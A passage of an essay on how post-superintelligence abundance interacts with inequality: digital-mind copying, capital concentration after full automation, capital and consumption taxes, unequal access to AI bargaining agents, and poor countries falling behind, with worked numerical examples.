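Two groups with different aims could both do well if one group's wants are easy to meet. *Convergence and Compromise* describes a majority who want a familiar kind of utopia and a minority who want as much wellbeing as possible. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority all the other reachable galaxies. Each group would get a future close to the best it could imagine, even though the majority would have only about one galaxy in 10 billion. In disputes like this, abundance makes relative shares unimportant to the group with modest wants.

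Two groups with linear aims have much less to offer each other. Suppose one wants pleasure and the other wants freedom, and each owns a galaxy. If they could fill both galaxies with societies almost perfect by both standards, each group would only double what it had. Many aims don't combine even that well. Forethought gives the example of two people who both value worship but disagree about which god deserves it. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* also considers mutually beneficial trade between linear groups much less likely, and warns that some groups might threaten to create things that others hate to extract resources from them.

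Linear groups can gain far more if they share a weaker aim. *Moral public goods are a big deal* describes a million people who each own a galaxy. Each values filling a galaxy with copies of themselves 1,000 times as much as filling it with happy civilisations, and cares nothing for other people's copies. Without an agreement, they all make copies. If they agree to create happy civilisations instead, each gets a million galaxies of something worth a thousandth as much, which is 1,000 times better than one galaxy of copies. But each would do better still by secretly making copies while the others keep the agreement. According to the paper, voluntary contracts probably can't solve this problem, and governments with the power to tax are the best available remedy.

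Waiting until everyone is rich could make a compromise harder. *Convergence and Compromise* notes that people who bargain while still fairly poor might accept a deal that secures ordinary comforts. Once they have those comforts, they have only any linear wants left to bargain over, and no offer can satisfy those. Growing wealth can therefore have the opposite effect from the one in the split-or-fight example.

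Trade can also move resources towards the people who always want more. In an example from Forethought, Annie has linear preferences and Bob has logarithmic ones. The economy has a 50% chance of booming, and each of them will receive 100 units if it does and 10 if it does not. Bob agrees to give Annie 30 units in a boom, and she agrees to give him 8 otherwise. Both expect to be better off, because Bob dislikes risk and Annie does not mind it. But if the boom comes, Annie ends up with 130 units and Bob with 70. Forethought suspects that bargains like this may lead people whose wants weaken to trade away most of their resources to people whose wants do not. The satisfied majority might then stop competing, while a few people with linear preferences competed for nearly everything.

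### Copies that use up the surplus

Even a surplus that met everyone's wants today could disappear if the population grew faster than output. This is the Malthusian objection, after the economist Thomas Malthus, who argued that population growth tends to keep most people close to subsistence. Human populations grow slowly enough for societies to adjust, but digital minds could multiply far faster.

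In Bostrom and colleagues' example of an economy rich enough for a $40,000 guarantee, average output is about $800,000 per person. Suppose output then doubles every year, which would be very fast, but the population doubles every month. After one year, the population has grown 4,096-fold, so average output has fallen to about $390 per person.

This can happen even if most minds don't want to multiply. If one mind in every 1,000 copies itself each month, its copies do the same, and the rest never copy themselves, the copiers make up just over half of the population after ten months. Bostrom and colleagues point out that rich countries let people have as many children as they like and support children whose parents cannot. That system would quickly collapse if some parents could create any number of children.

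Minds that earned their own living might still face the problem. Owners could keep copying good workers until wages barely covered the cost of running them, then switch off any that no longer earned enough to cover it. The economist Robin Hanson has modelled this outcome in detail, and Bostrom and colleagues think avoiding it would take global co-ordination.

They reply that societies could regulate reproduction, for instance by requiring anyone who creates a mind to give it an endowment. While the economy kept growing, the rules could allow some minds without an endowment, as long as the population grew no faster than output. This could work if the rules covered everyone. If one country opted out, the growing number of copies could drive down living standards there, and the copies could perhaps compete with everyone else for land and energy.

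If regulation required anyone who copied a mind to fund a good life for each copy, no copy would live in poverty, but people who wanted as many copies as possible would still have a reason to get richer. If a good life costs $40,000 a year and safe investments return 4 percent, each copy would need an endowment of $1 million. A person with $1 billion could then afford 1,000 copies, and a person with $2 billion could afford 2,000.

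## Who would own the wealth after full automation

Premise 4 is that everyone gets enough of what superintelligence makes cheap. A rich enough world could afford that, and the people who gained the most might choose to share. But under full automation, nearly all market income, before taxes and gifts, would go to whoever owned the machines.

In *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), the economist Thomas Piketty argued that wealth tends to concentrate over generations because the rich save more of their income and earn higher returns on their savings. Many economists replied that the historical evidence does not support this. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) agree with his critics about the past but think full automation would cause wealth to concentrate as he described.

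### Why more capital has meant higher wages

Capital is everything productive other than labour, such as a barber's chair or factory equipment. A carpenter gains a lot from a first hammer and very little from a third. So as owners accumulate hammers, they earn less from each one, and carpenters earn more because there are too few of them to use all the hammers.

The strength of this effect depends on how easily firms can replace labour with capital. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, *σ*, which is the percentage by which firms raise their ratio of capital to labour when wages rise by 1 percent relative to the cost of capital. Accumulating capital reduces capital's share of total income if *σ* is below 1, when capital and labour are called *gross complements*, and increases it if *σ* is above 1, when they are called *gross substitutes*.

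In an economy where *σ* is constant, with *K* units of capital and *L* units of labour,

capital income ÷ labour income = *c* × (*K*/*L*)<sup>(*σ* − 1)/*σ*</sup>

where *c* is a constant. Suppose capital starts with 40 percent of income and then grows a hundredfold, while the number of workers and the technology stay the same.

| *σ* | Capital's share of income afterwards | Total income of capital owners | Wages |
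|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.7% | falls by 97% | 2.7 times as high |
| 2 | 87% | 46 times as high | 4.6 times as high |
| Infinite | 98.5% | 100 times as high | unchanged |

With *σ* at 0.5, the owners have a hundred times as much capital and earn almost nothing from it. Trammell and Patel compare them to the owners of oases who dig so many new wells that the desert turns into a swamp. With *σ* at 2, wages rise even more, because the extra machines add so much to output, but the owners' income grows ten times as much as the workers'. Pay can therefore rise while labour's share of income falls. Adding capital fails to raise wages only if *σ* is infinite, which means machines can replace workers at a fixed rate in everything. In that case, wages would fall if machines became cheaper.

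Most evidence so far puts *σ* below 1. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour, at least in the United States. They also point out that inventors mostly try to save labour, which suggests that firms are short of it. Even highly automated industries depend on people somewhere in their supply chains. Trammell told Patel that capital earns only about half of the income from American computers and electronics when the whole supply chain is counted, including the people who make the machines that make the machines.

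Full automation would end the shortage of workers, because robots could do the manual work and build more robots. Trammell and Patel's argument allows for people to keep some jobs, as long as each good has a machine-made version that customers accept as a fairly close substitute.

Capital's share could still fall if people had all the machine-made goods they wanted and spent most of their money on human work, as in Trammell's example of cars and live music. But he told Patel that people who always want more of these goods would have more reason to save, and would end up with most of the wealth. Total spending would then reflect their tastes, and capital's share would approach 100 percent.

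### Labour's share so far

American workers' share of income was 52.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*), down from 63.9 percent in early 2000 and the lowest since the series began in 1947 (Crosby, 2026, *A new low for American workers*). By a different measure, 2026 may be the only year since 1929 in which workers get less than half of the country's income (Main Street Independent, 2026, *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter*).

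The timing makes AI an unlikely cause of most of the fall in labor's share of US income. Federal Reserve official Barr dates the start of the fall to 2001 (EconoTimes, *US labor share of national income falls to record low*, 2026). *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) shows that by 2010 the share had already dropped to between 54 and 57 percent, where it stayed for most of the next 15 years. Imas told Patel that some of the fall may only reflect changes in statisticians' methods, and one paper finds no decline when it keeps the accounting constant.

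A falling labour share doesn't prove that capital and labour have become gross substitutes. Companies with more market power can raise their prices and keep the extra profit, which lowers labour's share even if machines replace no workers. Crosby reports that corporate profits rose 9 percent in one quarter of 2026, which is consistent with either substitution or greater market power.

### From capital's share to a few owners

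If capital earned all the income but everyone owned equal amounts of capital, incomes would be equal. Trammell and Patel's argument therefore also depends on who owns the capital. They measure inequality by the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States, it is 0.42 for income before taxes and benefits and 0.75 for wealth. If wages disappeared and all wealth earned the same return, the coefficient for income would rise to about 0.75.

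Trammell and Patel expect inequality to rise further because rich and poor people own different kinds of capital. The poorer half of Americans hold about half of their wealth in property, mostly their own homes, which don't help make robots or run data centres. Company shares should do much better, but the richest 1 percent of households own 54 percent of publicly traded shares, while the bottom half own 1 percent. Trammell and Patel suggest that the Gini coefficient for incomes might settle at around 0.95, even if everyone saved and earned at the same rate from then on. The highest any country has recorded is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

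Wealth is already becoming more concentrated. *The Top 1% Now Hold 32.5% of U.S. Household Wealth* (Beren, 2026) reports that the top 1 percent of American households hold 32.5 percent of household wealth, the largest share since the Federal Reserve's records began in 1989, while the bottom half hold 2.3 percent. *The new K-shaped economy splits the rich from the ultra-rich* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the wealth of the top 0.1 percent has more than doubled since 2019, while that of the rest of the top 1 percent has grown by 68 percent. These are changes in the market value of assets, so a fall in share prices could reverse some of them.

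Trammell and Patel think the gap would keep widening after full automation because the rich have always tended to save more and can buy investments that others can't. In the United States, private firms held 8 percent of corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19 percent now. A young company's value often lies in secret technology, which large investors can pay experts to examine but small investors have to take on trust. And if a few people owned nearly everything, a company would have little reason to sell shares to the public.

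The argument about private firms looks weaker than it did. In June 2026 Trammell told Patel that OpenAI and Anthropic both seemed likely to go public soon. His best guess was that investing in the whole economy would get easier. The argument about saving doesn't depend on this, because even if everyone could buy the same fund, people who reinvested more of their returns would see their wealth grow faster.

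Inheritance would also matter more. At present, young people can save from their wages, and entrepreneurs who start with little make some of the largest new fortunes. Trammell and Patel expect both routes to close. They also expect poor countries to lose the chance to catch up by using their workers more productively. A child's eventual wealth would then depend on how much the parents had per child and how much of it they passed on. In the past, heirs squandered many fortunes. Families could prevent this with trusts that forbid heirs to spend the capital, and parents who never died could keep their wealth themselves.

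### Two families

Suppose two families each start with $1 million and earn 20 percent a year. One reinvests half of its return, so its wealth grows by 10 percent a year. The other is thriftier and reinvests nine tenths, so its wealth grows by 18 percent. After 50 years, their wealth has multiplied by

1.10<sup>50</sup> ≈ 117 and 1.18<sup>50</sup> ≈ 3,900

One family has $117 million and the other has $3.9 billion, about 33 times as much. Neither has become poorer, and the gap isn't due to cheating or luck. The ratio doubles roughly every ten years, so after a century it would be about 1,100. Abundance and relative inequality can therefore grow together.

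Differences in saving widen the gap in ownership much more than the gap in living standards. At the start, the thrifty family spends $20,000 a year and the other $100,000. The thrifty family's spending takes 23 years to catch up, and after 50 years it spends about $79 million a year and the other $12 million, a difference of less than seven times. In an economy without wages, everyone else with wealth would be in the position of whichever family they most resembled, but the quarter of Americans who have no wealth, or only debts, would have nothing to reinvest.

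The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital* (2026), thinks the 33-fold gap need not matter. He would be delighted to let other people own galaxies if he had a thousand times what he has now and neither he nor his family aged or died. According to Mowshowitz, Patel finds it hard to justify a world in which ordinary people get $10 million a year while the heirs of Google's co-founder Larry Page own galaxies. Mowshowitz's preference is a good reason to accept the weak claim, but it supports the strong claim only for people who share it. He also makes an exception himself, because he thinks people are often right to fear that great wealth will turn into power.

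### Whether ranks would freeze

The writer Rudolf Laine reached a conclusion similar to Trammell and Patel's through an argument about social mobility, which begins with how hard it is to turn money into results. For example, Jeff Bezos founded the rocket company Blue Origin two years before Elon Musk founded SpaceX, yet Blue Origin fell far behind. Exceptional people are rare and hard to recognise, and many of them care more about their work than about pay. Talented outsiders can therefore sell their skills, and some of them become rich or powerful by doing so.

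An AI engineer would have none of these drawbacks for investors, since anyone who could pay for the computing power could run a thousand copies. Investors would no longer need human founders, and outsiders would lose their main way to advance. Laine thinks a universal income could still keep everybody comfortable, but he worries about a society in which important people owe their position to what an ancestor owned before full automation.

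Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, replies to Laine in *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*. He summarises Laine as saying that everybody would have roughly equally good AI investment advisers and so would earn the same return, which would fix each person's share of wealth permanently. But equal returns alone would not freeze ranks, because the thrifty family in the example would overtake the other after about 66 years even if it had started with a hundredth of the other's wealth. Ranks freeze only if people also save at the same rate, or if the rich earn enough more to make up for saving less. If the rich family earned 36 percent and reinvested half, its wealth would also grow by 18 percent a year, and the thrifty family would never catch up.

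Laine disagrees with Trammell and Patel about whether wealth gaps would stay the same or grow. All three agree that work would no longer change anyone's rank, which is the claim that full automation most directly supports.

Alexander gives eight reasons why wealth rankings might not become permanent, several of them deliberately outlandish. Rich people might divide their fortunes among thousands of children, though he doubts this would matter much, since others would keep theirs whole. He also imagines a universal income of $50,000 a year during a boom in which investments grow a thousandfold in a year. Someone who invested half of that income would have $25 million a year later, while a neighbour who spent it all would have only the next $50,000. New inequalities could therefore appear among people who started with nothing. They could also appear between generations, because people alive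 at the start would have had centuries longer to invest than those born later.

Alexander finds a political reason most convincing. Voters tolerate large fortunes partly because they think economic growth depends on them. They might be less tolerant of immortal billionaires who did no work, and might tax them until their wealth grew more slowly than the economy. This would require a government that still answered to voters and could enforce taxes on the richest people in the world.

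In *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* (2026), Alexander adds that permanent rule by the rich is only a narrow possibility between human extinction and plenty for everyone. Even then, he writes, people should be fine, because Anthropic's Dario Amodei has pledged to give away 10 percent of his wealth, and a tenth of a few galaxies would give everyone else a moon. This example of epsilon-magnanimity makes poverty look unlikely, provided that people like Amodei end up with the galaxies and keep their word. Everyone else's position would still depend on gifts.

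### How far capital could accumulate

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that AI could raise capital's share of income but doubts that it would reach 100 percent. For that, capital would have to be a perfect substitute for labor (an infinite *σ*) or grow without limit. People build more machines only if the return covers the value the machines lose each year, plus a reward for waiting. Fast progress makes machines obsolete quickly, so AI hardware might lose 30 percent of its value a year. If savers want another 3 percent, each new machine has to earn 33 percent a year, however many there already are. A shortage of land or energy could eventually push the return below that, and people would then stop adding machines, perhaps with capital's share at 70 or 80 percent.

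Mowshowitz replies that Albrecht's objection misses the point, since Trammell and Patel are writing about a world where capital has already replaced labour completely. That is a fair reading of their essay, but the objection is still useful for the decades before such a world arrives, and would remain so if it never did. If workers kept 20 or 30 percent of a much larger total income, most people could live well without owning capital.

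Albrecht's limit does less to restrain relative inequality, because it applies to the total amount of capital and not to who owns it. Once accumulation stopped, the return on capital would be just high enough for the most patient savers to keep what they had. Less patient people would gradually sell their capital to them in order to spend more. Ownership could therefore become concentrated among a few people even if the total amount of capital stopped growing.

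### Taxing capital when it is the only input

Trammell and Patel propose a global tax on capital, with higher rates for larger fortunes. They would tax large inheritances most heavily and subsidise small ones. People tend to care less about their heirs' money than their own, so taxing inheritances should do less to discourage saving.

The tax has to be global because machines can move. Suppose an investor has equal capital in two countries, and one of them raises its tax, so the investor puts all new returns into the other. If capital earns 5 percent a year, the low-tax country will have twice as much of the investor's capital as the other in about eight years. At 50 percent, it takes one year. Robot factories also would not need to stay near skilled workers. Governments could instead tax land, which can't leave, but Trammell and Patel put the income from natural resources at only about 5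 percent of the world total, too little to offset the inequality they expect.

Albrecht argues that even a perfectly co-ordinated tax would hurt workers while people still work for wages. If savers insist on 3 percent after tax and the government takes 40 percent of their return, machines have to earn 5 percent before tax. Savers will build fewer machines until returns rise to that level, which leaves workers with less equipment and lower wages. The easier it is to build machines or do without them, the more of the tax falls on wages. This objection is strongest against introducing such a tax now, and it weakens as automation advances because fewer people will earn wages.

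Taxes that reduce saving would do more harm to growth as wages disappeared. If capital is the only input, output is proportional to the amount of capital, and the economy grows only as fast as people accumulate more. Economists call this an AK economy, after the formula *Y* = *AK*, where *Y* is output, *K* is capital, and *A* is output per unit of capital. In such an economy, a tax that reduces saving permanently lowers the growth rate, as Trammell and Patel concede.

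The two families show how large this cost could be. A tax of about 44 percent on the thrifty family's return would hold its growth to 10 percent a year and keep the families equal. After 50 years, the thrifty family would have $117 million instead of $3.9 billion. The economy would lose that investment if the people who received the tax revenue spent it all, and would lose less if they saved some. Even so, the family would be as rich after 50 years as it could have been after 29 without the tax. For someone who only wants to end poverty, this is just a delay in reaching enormous wealth, and a much smaller tax would be enough anyway. But a government that wanted to stop relative inequality from growing would have to keep the full tax and accept the lost investment every year.

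Taxing spending would avoid most of this cost. *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) shows that in an AK economy, a consumption tax with a permanently fixed rate does not discourage saving, because people pay the same rate whether they spend now or later. If the government shared out the revenue equally, it could bring everyone's consumption as close to equal as it liked by setting the rate high enough. In practice, people would respond to very high rates by evading the tax or making more things at home. Korinek and Lockwood therefore recommend some tax on capital income if the government can't raise the consumption tax far enough.

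In a note added in January 2026, Trammell and Patel agree that a flat tax on consumption would not slow growth, but reply that capital would still end up in very few hands. The thrifty family would pay more tax as it spent more, but its wealth could keep growing by 18 percent a year. If the aim is to equalise living standards, a consumption tax is clearly better. They want a progressive tax on capital because they also care who owns the machines and holds the power that comes with them.

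A consumption tax would also fail if most resources never went to human consumption. Korinek and Lockwood consider an economy in which autonomous AI systems produce most of the value and use much of it for their own purposes. In a simple version of their model, the best policy is to take about 4 percent of the AI systems' capital each year for people's benefit and let the rest grow. This rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, so more patient people would take less each year.

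### Whether the owners would keep what they own

All these calculations assume that people who own capital before the transition still own it afterwards. Mowshowitz thinks the argument in Trammell and Patel's essay depends mostly on this assumption, which they never defend. It requires governments to respect property claims of any size, even over galaxies, and humans to remain the main owners and make sensible decisions in a world of much more capable minds. He grants that if all this held, extreme inequality would follow by simple arithmetic. *On Owning Galaxies* more bluntly attributes the belief that OpenAI shares will one day buy moons to a lack of imagination.

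Trammell and Patel could answer that they only set out to explore what follows from Piketty's model in an automated world. That is a reasonable aim, but it makes their conclusion conditional on property rights lasting. Property has often changed hands in revolutions and conquests, and superintelligence could be a bigger upheaval than any of them. Their remedy also depends on weakening property rights, since a government strong enough to tax every large fortune worldwide could presumably confiscate those fortunes too.

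Human owners could also fall behind without confiscation. If the law let AI systems own property, perhaps to make trade with them easier, some might reinvest everything they earned. An AI system that started with $1 million and earned 20 percent a year would then have about $9.1 billion after 50 years, more than twice as much as the thrifty family. Mowshowitz agrees with the AI researcher Jan Kulveit that humans' share of capital would eventually fall to about zero in such a world. The two families would still be far richer than they were at the start, as long as the new owners respected the families' claims.

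## Unequal access to AI between people, firms and countries

People who are equally wealthy can still have unequal access to AI, for example because a government restricts who may buy the best system. Once even the worst AI on sale is superb, such gaps will stop mattering for some uses of AI but not for others, so this improvement only partly supports the strong claim.

### Consumption, contests and security

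People consume AI when they use it for its direct benefit to them, as in medicine, tutoring or entertainment. Suppose the best AI doctor misdiagnoses 1 percent of patients and a cheap one misdiagnoses 10 percent. This is a serious gap, since the cheap one misdiagnoses nine more patients in every 100. If later versions of both make a thousandth as many mistakes, the difference shrinks to about one patient in 11,000. The best doctor still makes a tenth as many mistakes as the cheap one, but hardly any patient has a reason to care which one they use.

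In a contest such as a lawsuit, the result depends on whose AI is stronger. Suppose two people have equally good cases, and each person's chance of winning is proportional to the strength of their AI lawyer. If the strengths are 1 and 10, the weaker side wins one case in 11. If they rise to 100 and 10,000, the weaker side wins only one in 101, even though its lawyer is a hundred times stronger. Abundance can make losing less painful, since a rich person who loses a car can buy another, but it does not help a parent who loses custody of a child.

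The same AI can serve both purposes. For example, an AI tutor can help a child understand fractions and later help them compete for a university place.

A security advantage may let one side coerce the other. Suppose two countries have equally excellent AI doctors, but one can shut down the other's power grid without fear of retaliation. It could demand a mine or a change in the law, and the other might give in without a fight. Abundance would improve the weaker country's hospitals without giving it a way to protect them. Unlike the loser of a lawsuit, whose losses are limited by a court, the weaker country could lose everything it has gained from AI.

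### AI agents that bargain for their users

In *Agentic Inequality*, Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025) study unequal access to AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks on a user's behalf. People may differ in whether they can use an agent at all, how good it is, and how many they can run. The paper argues that agents create a new kind of inequality, partly because they can compete directly with one another.

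Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested this with real people and real goods. In December 2025, 69 employees each got $100 and an agent, which interviewed them about what they wanted to buy and sell. The agents then traded without human help. Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, everyone's agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller, weaker model. Participants did not know about the difference until they had completed a survey. They then exchanged the goods their agents had traded in one of the all-Opus runs, which produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

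For the same item, sellers using Opus got $2.68 more on average than sellers using Haiku, and buyers using Opus paid $2.45 less. The average price was about $20, so each advantage was roughly an eighth of the price. Opus users also completed about two more deals each. One broken folding bicycle went for $65 when Opus sold it for its owner and $38 when Haiku did, to the same buyer.

The people with the weaker agent showed no clear sign of noticing. On a fairness scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Haiku's deals 4.06 and Opus's 4.05. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time. However, the survey could have been too small to detect a modest ability to tell the difference, and colleagues trading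 ping-pong balls may pay less attention than someone selling a house.

The gap therefore cost Haiku's users money without making them envious. Relative position can apparently affect people's welfare even when it doesn't affect their motivation. Customers who don't notice that their agent is bad won't switch to a better one, so competition between AI companies may not close the gap.

*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) used nine AI models to simulate bargaining over cars, electronics and houses. Compared with deals in which DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest models, represented both sides, sellers who used a weaker model against it took in 9.5 percent less on average, and buyers who did so paid about 2 percent more. For a shop with a 10 percent profit margin, a 9.5 percent fall in revenue would wipe out nearly all the profit. The simulation had no human users, so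 it could not test whether people would notice that they were getting worse deals.

A more capable AI model does not always negotiate a better deal. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) reports on 9,840 simulated negotiations between a supplier and a buyer with private information about demand. Against the same seller, a buyer's share of the joint gain fell from 37.9 to 35.2 percent when it used OpenAI's weaker GPT-5-mini instead of GPT-5.2. But this pattern did not hold across models from different companies. As a seller against other companies' best models, Alibaba's best Qwen model kept only 27 percent of the joint gain, while Google's Gemini kept 48 percent.

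An AI agent can be good enough at avoiding loss-making deals, much as a person can have enough to consume. In Liang and Xu's experiment, the weakest models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2 percent of negotiations. Mid-range models did so in 0.6 percent and the best models never did, so upgrading from a mid-range model prevented few further mistakes. But better agents cannot give both sides a larger share of the gain from a deal.

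An agent's instructions can also affect the share it gets in bargaining. Differences in how patient agents were told to be accounted for 90 percent of the variation in shares that Liang and Xu's design produced. Anyone can tell an agent to be patient, but bargaining theory suggests that the advantage comes from being more patient than the other side, so it would disappear if everyone did this. Anthropic found no significant benefit from telling agents to bargain aggressively.

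People without an AI agent may even gain when others use one. In the trading games in *Choose Your Agent* (2026), some players could let an AI delegate make offers for them. Those who declined ended up with more on average than those who accepted. The AI's offers created more joint value than people's own, and the players who received them could share in that value. This is good evidence that trade between unequal parties need not be zero-sum, though an agent built to take as much as possible from the other side might behave differently.

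Trading in financial markets is closer to a pure contest, because a trader who beats the market does so at other traders' expense. *LiveTradeBench* (2025) ran models in live markets for 50 days and found that high scores on general tests did not necessarily bring better trading results. *When Agents Trade* (2025) found no model that was consistently best. One trading agent made 3.79 percent on one stock with GPT-4.1 and lost 6.89 percent on it with Claude Sonnet 4. Luck matters a lot over such short periods, so these results don't rule out that better models have an advantage that would show up over years.

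It is unclear whether any of this would carry over to superintelligence. Haiku 4.5 was far more capable than any model on sale three years earlier, but its users still got worse prices than Opus users, so rising quality alone had not removed the advantage of a stronger model. Ordinary competition may do more to protect people with weak agents, since a shopper who can buy bread at a posted price from five bakeries doesn't need a skilled negotiator.

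*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) mentions two remedies that others have proposed: a basic agent for everybody, and credentials that would let agents deal only with others of similar ability. Credentials could work in a market, where people choose their trading partners, but they would not help the target of a lawsuit or a cyberattack, because the stronger side chooses whom to attack.

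### Superintelligence for everyone

A more ambitious remedy is to give everybody the best system. Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, a 2026 essay by its founder Mark Zuckerberg, supports this with three thought experiments. One person with a superintelligent lawyer could win in court even when they were wrong, one person with a superintelligence for cybersecurity could break into almost anything, and one business with superintelligence would beat all the others. If everyone had these tools, the essay argues, justice would be fairer than it is now, people would make their own systems safer, and markets would be more dynamic.

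In all three examples, relative access matters in contests and security. The examples compare a world where one party has superintelligence with one where everyone has it, and leave out worlds where everyone has some and a few have much more. Meta's own plan would produce such a world, with free versions for billions of people and an auction for those who want to pay for more computing power. Two people in a lawsuit might then use the same model, but the richer one could run it for a thousand times as long.

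How much running more AI agents would help depends on the task. Sharp and colleagues cite evidence that adding agents improves results on hard problems, but that the benefit can fall sharply if the agents are all alike. For example, a thousand copies of the same AI lawyer may keep finding the same argument.

Meta also opposes equality in security, saying that society must always give defenders, such as the police and the armed forces, more power and resources than the people they guard against. It expects AI eventually to make most of the world's code verifiably secure. If that happened, cybersecurity would become more like medicine, because even the strongest attacker cannot exploit a flaw that doesn't exist, though secure code would not prevent physical attacks such as missile strikes.

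In a reply for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, Karryl Kim Sagun Trajano and Brendan Luyt object that access depends not only on an affordable product but also on who controls the chips, energy and infrastructure, which are very unevenly developed across Southeast Asia. They add that a company can make its users more capable while increasing its own power. Their example is subsidised Facebook access in poor countries, which Zuckerberg defended in 2015 and which they think mainly benefited Facebook. Equal access among users can therefore leave them all dependent on the same supplier, though the objection doesn't show that wide access would be bad for them.

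### The permanent periphery

Most countries use AI that is developed elsewhere. Leicht, in *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, counts 193 countries that have no frontier AI developer to tax or regulate. He assumes that AI will keep improving, that American developers will collect most of the gains, and that power will go to whoever uses the best AI most effectively. Americans would then have some protection that workers in Portugal or Brazil lack, because Americans can vote for a government that taxes the developers.

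Leicht expects the United States to restrict foreign access because foreign rivals can train copies on a model's answers, criminals can misuse it, and computing power is scarce. Anthropic first released its Mythos model in April 2026 to selected users, who included no company or government outside the United States. By late May, a handful of American firms had a two-month head start with the most capable model. Leicht writes that they had reportedly used it only to strengthen their defences against cyberattacks, but warns that the effects of a permanent two-month lag could compound as models become useful for research and production.

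He also argues that in cyber conflict, financial trading and some services, the level of AI a country needs depends on what its rivals have, so no fixed level is enough. For example, a country's exporters may lose customers to foreign companies that use better AI, even if the exporters work as well as before.

Countries on Leicht's permanent periphery would still get richer, and their people would have better medicine and more leisure than today. But exports such as Japanese machines and Milanese suits would buy an ever smaller share of the world's output. For these countries, the weak claim would hold but the strong one would not. Leicht compares such a country to an eighteenth-century society that kept improving its sailing ships and later encountered steel-hulled steamships.

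Leicht thinks countries are most likely to be left behind if they try to be self-sufficient. South Korea and Taiwan protected their industries for a time and then rejoined world markets, but they were growing faster than everyone else. A country that shut out the best AI would have to rejoin a world whose growth had sped up without it. Leicht recommends that countries host American data centres in return for guaranteed access, and specialise in things that AI producers need, such as the Dutch machines that print advanced chips. This advice suggests a limit to his fears, since a country that controls an essential input can bargain.

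### Why poor countries might stop catching up

For about the past 75 years, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest. Trammell and Patel attribute this to underused labour. A poor country can import modern machines and methods, which quickly make its workers more productive, while a rich country has to wait for new inventions. The Argument's *We may miss the sweatshops* adds that this catch-up growth relies on rich countries benefiting from cheap labour abroad. Japan, South Korea and China all grew this way, each faster than the one before.

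Full automation would remove the advantage that cheap labor gives poorer countries, because a factory owner who can run robots anywhere has no reason to look for cheap workers. Korinek and Stiglitz, in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, warn that AI could reverse the gains that developing countries have made from world trade over the past half century. In Trammell and Patel's account, countries' incomes per person would stay roughly proportional to the capital they started with.

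Suppose one country has $10,000 of capital per person and another has $200,000, and both reinvest enough for their capital to grow by 20 percent a year. After ten years, they have about $62,000 and $1.24 million per person. The poorer country has six times as much as before, but the richer one still has 20 times as much as the poorer one, which can no longer catch up the way South Korea did. Selling natural resources could help a few countries, though foreigners often own them. Trammell and Patel estimate that foreigners own about half of South Africa's.

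The gap could also widen. Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026) begins with Mali, whose income per person was about a fifth of Britain's in 1800 and is about a twenty-fifth now. The Industrial Revolution reached Britain before it reached Mali.

One reason for such delays is that low wages make automation less profitable. If a robot costs $50,000 a year and replaces a worker in Seattle who costs $65,000, the employer saves $15,000. In Lilongwe, the capital of Malawi, where the worker costs $2,000, the same robot loses $48,000. The employer there will wait until robots are much cheaper. In Coefficient Giving's model, the wait is

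lag = (time for machine costs to halve) × log<sub>2</sub>(cost disadvantage)

If machines cost ten times as much relative to wages in a poor country as in a rich one, and their cost halves every three years, they become competitive with workers in the poor country about ten years later.

When one country trails another by a fixed number of years, faster growth widens the income gap between them. Coefficient Giving compares this to two cyclists 30 seconds apart, who get farther apart on the road when the leader starts downhill. At 2 percent annual growth, a country ten years behind has about 82 percent of the leader's income. At 18 percent, the growth rate Coefficient Giving assumes under full automation, it has about 19 percent.

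Its central scenario covers the 5.4 billion people in low- and middle-income countries outside China. After 25 years, their average income is about a fifth of what it would have been if they had adopted AI without delay. This is forgone income, not a fall from today's level. The scenario requires robots that can do most physical work. Coefficient Giving concedes that the problem would be much less important without them, because poor countries could specialise in physical work for export.

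### Cheap and open models

However, AI could spread much faster than earlier technologies. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so that others can run the models themselves. Imas told Patel that if such open models stay six to nine months behind the best, everyone will soon have whatever the leaders have. Poor countries might even skip a stage of technology, as Nigeria did when mobile banking became more common there than in Germany.

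Imas also asked whether AI would be more like electricity, where most of the benefit goes to users, or social media, where the platforms kept much of the gain. If AI resembles electricity, companies of all kinds will profit from it, and a poor country could share in the gains by buying a broad fund of company shares. Trammell agreed that poor countries should start investing now, because a little saving could turn into a lot of consumption if returns were very high. Patel doubted that Nigeria owned much of Anthropic or of SK Hynix, the Korean maker of memory chips.

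Open weights remove only one obstacle. Sharp and colleagues point out that users still need computing power and engineers, and Leicht sees signs that Chinese companies are giving up open release. But Coefficient Giving's formula implies that faster progress would shorten the lag. If machine costs halved every year instead of every three, a country with a tenfold disadvantage would be about 3.3 years behind. At 18 percent growth, the leader's income would then be 1.7 times the follower's, instead of more than five times.

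The argument that cheap models make unequal access less important is strongest for consumption. A clinic in Mali could give its patients nearly the same care with last year's AI doctor as with this year's. But for a Malian exporter or a defence ministry, having a model six months older than its rivals' could still be decisive.

### Relative gains between states

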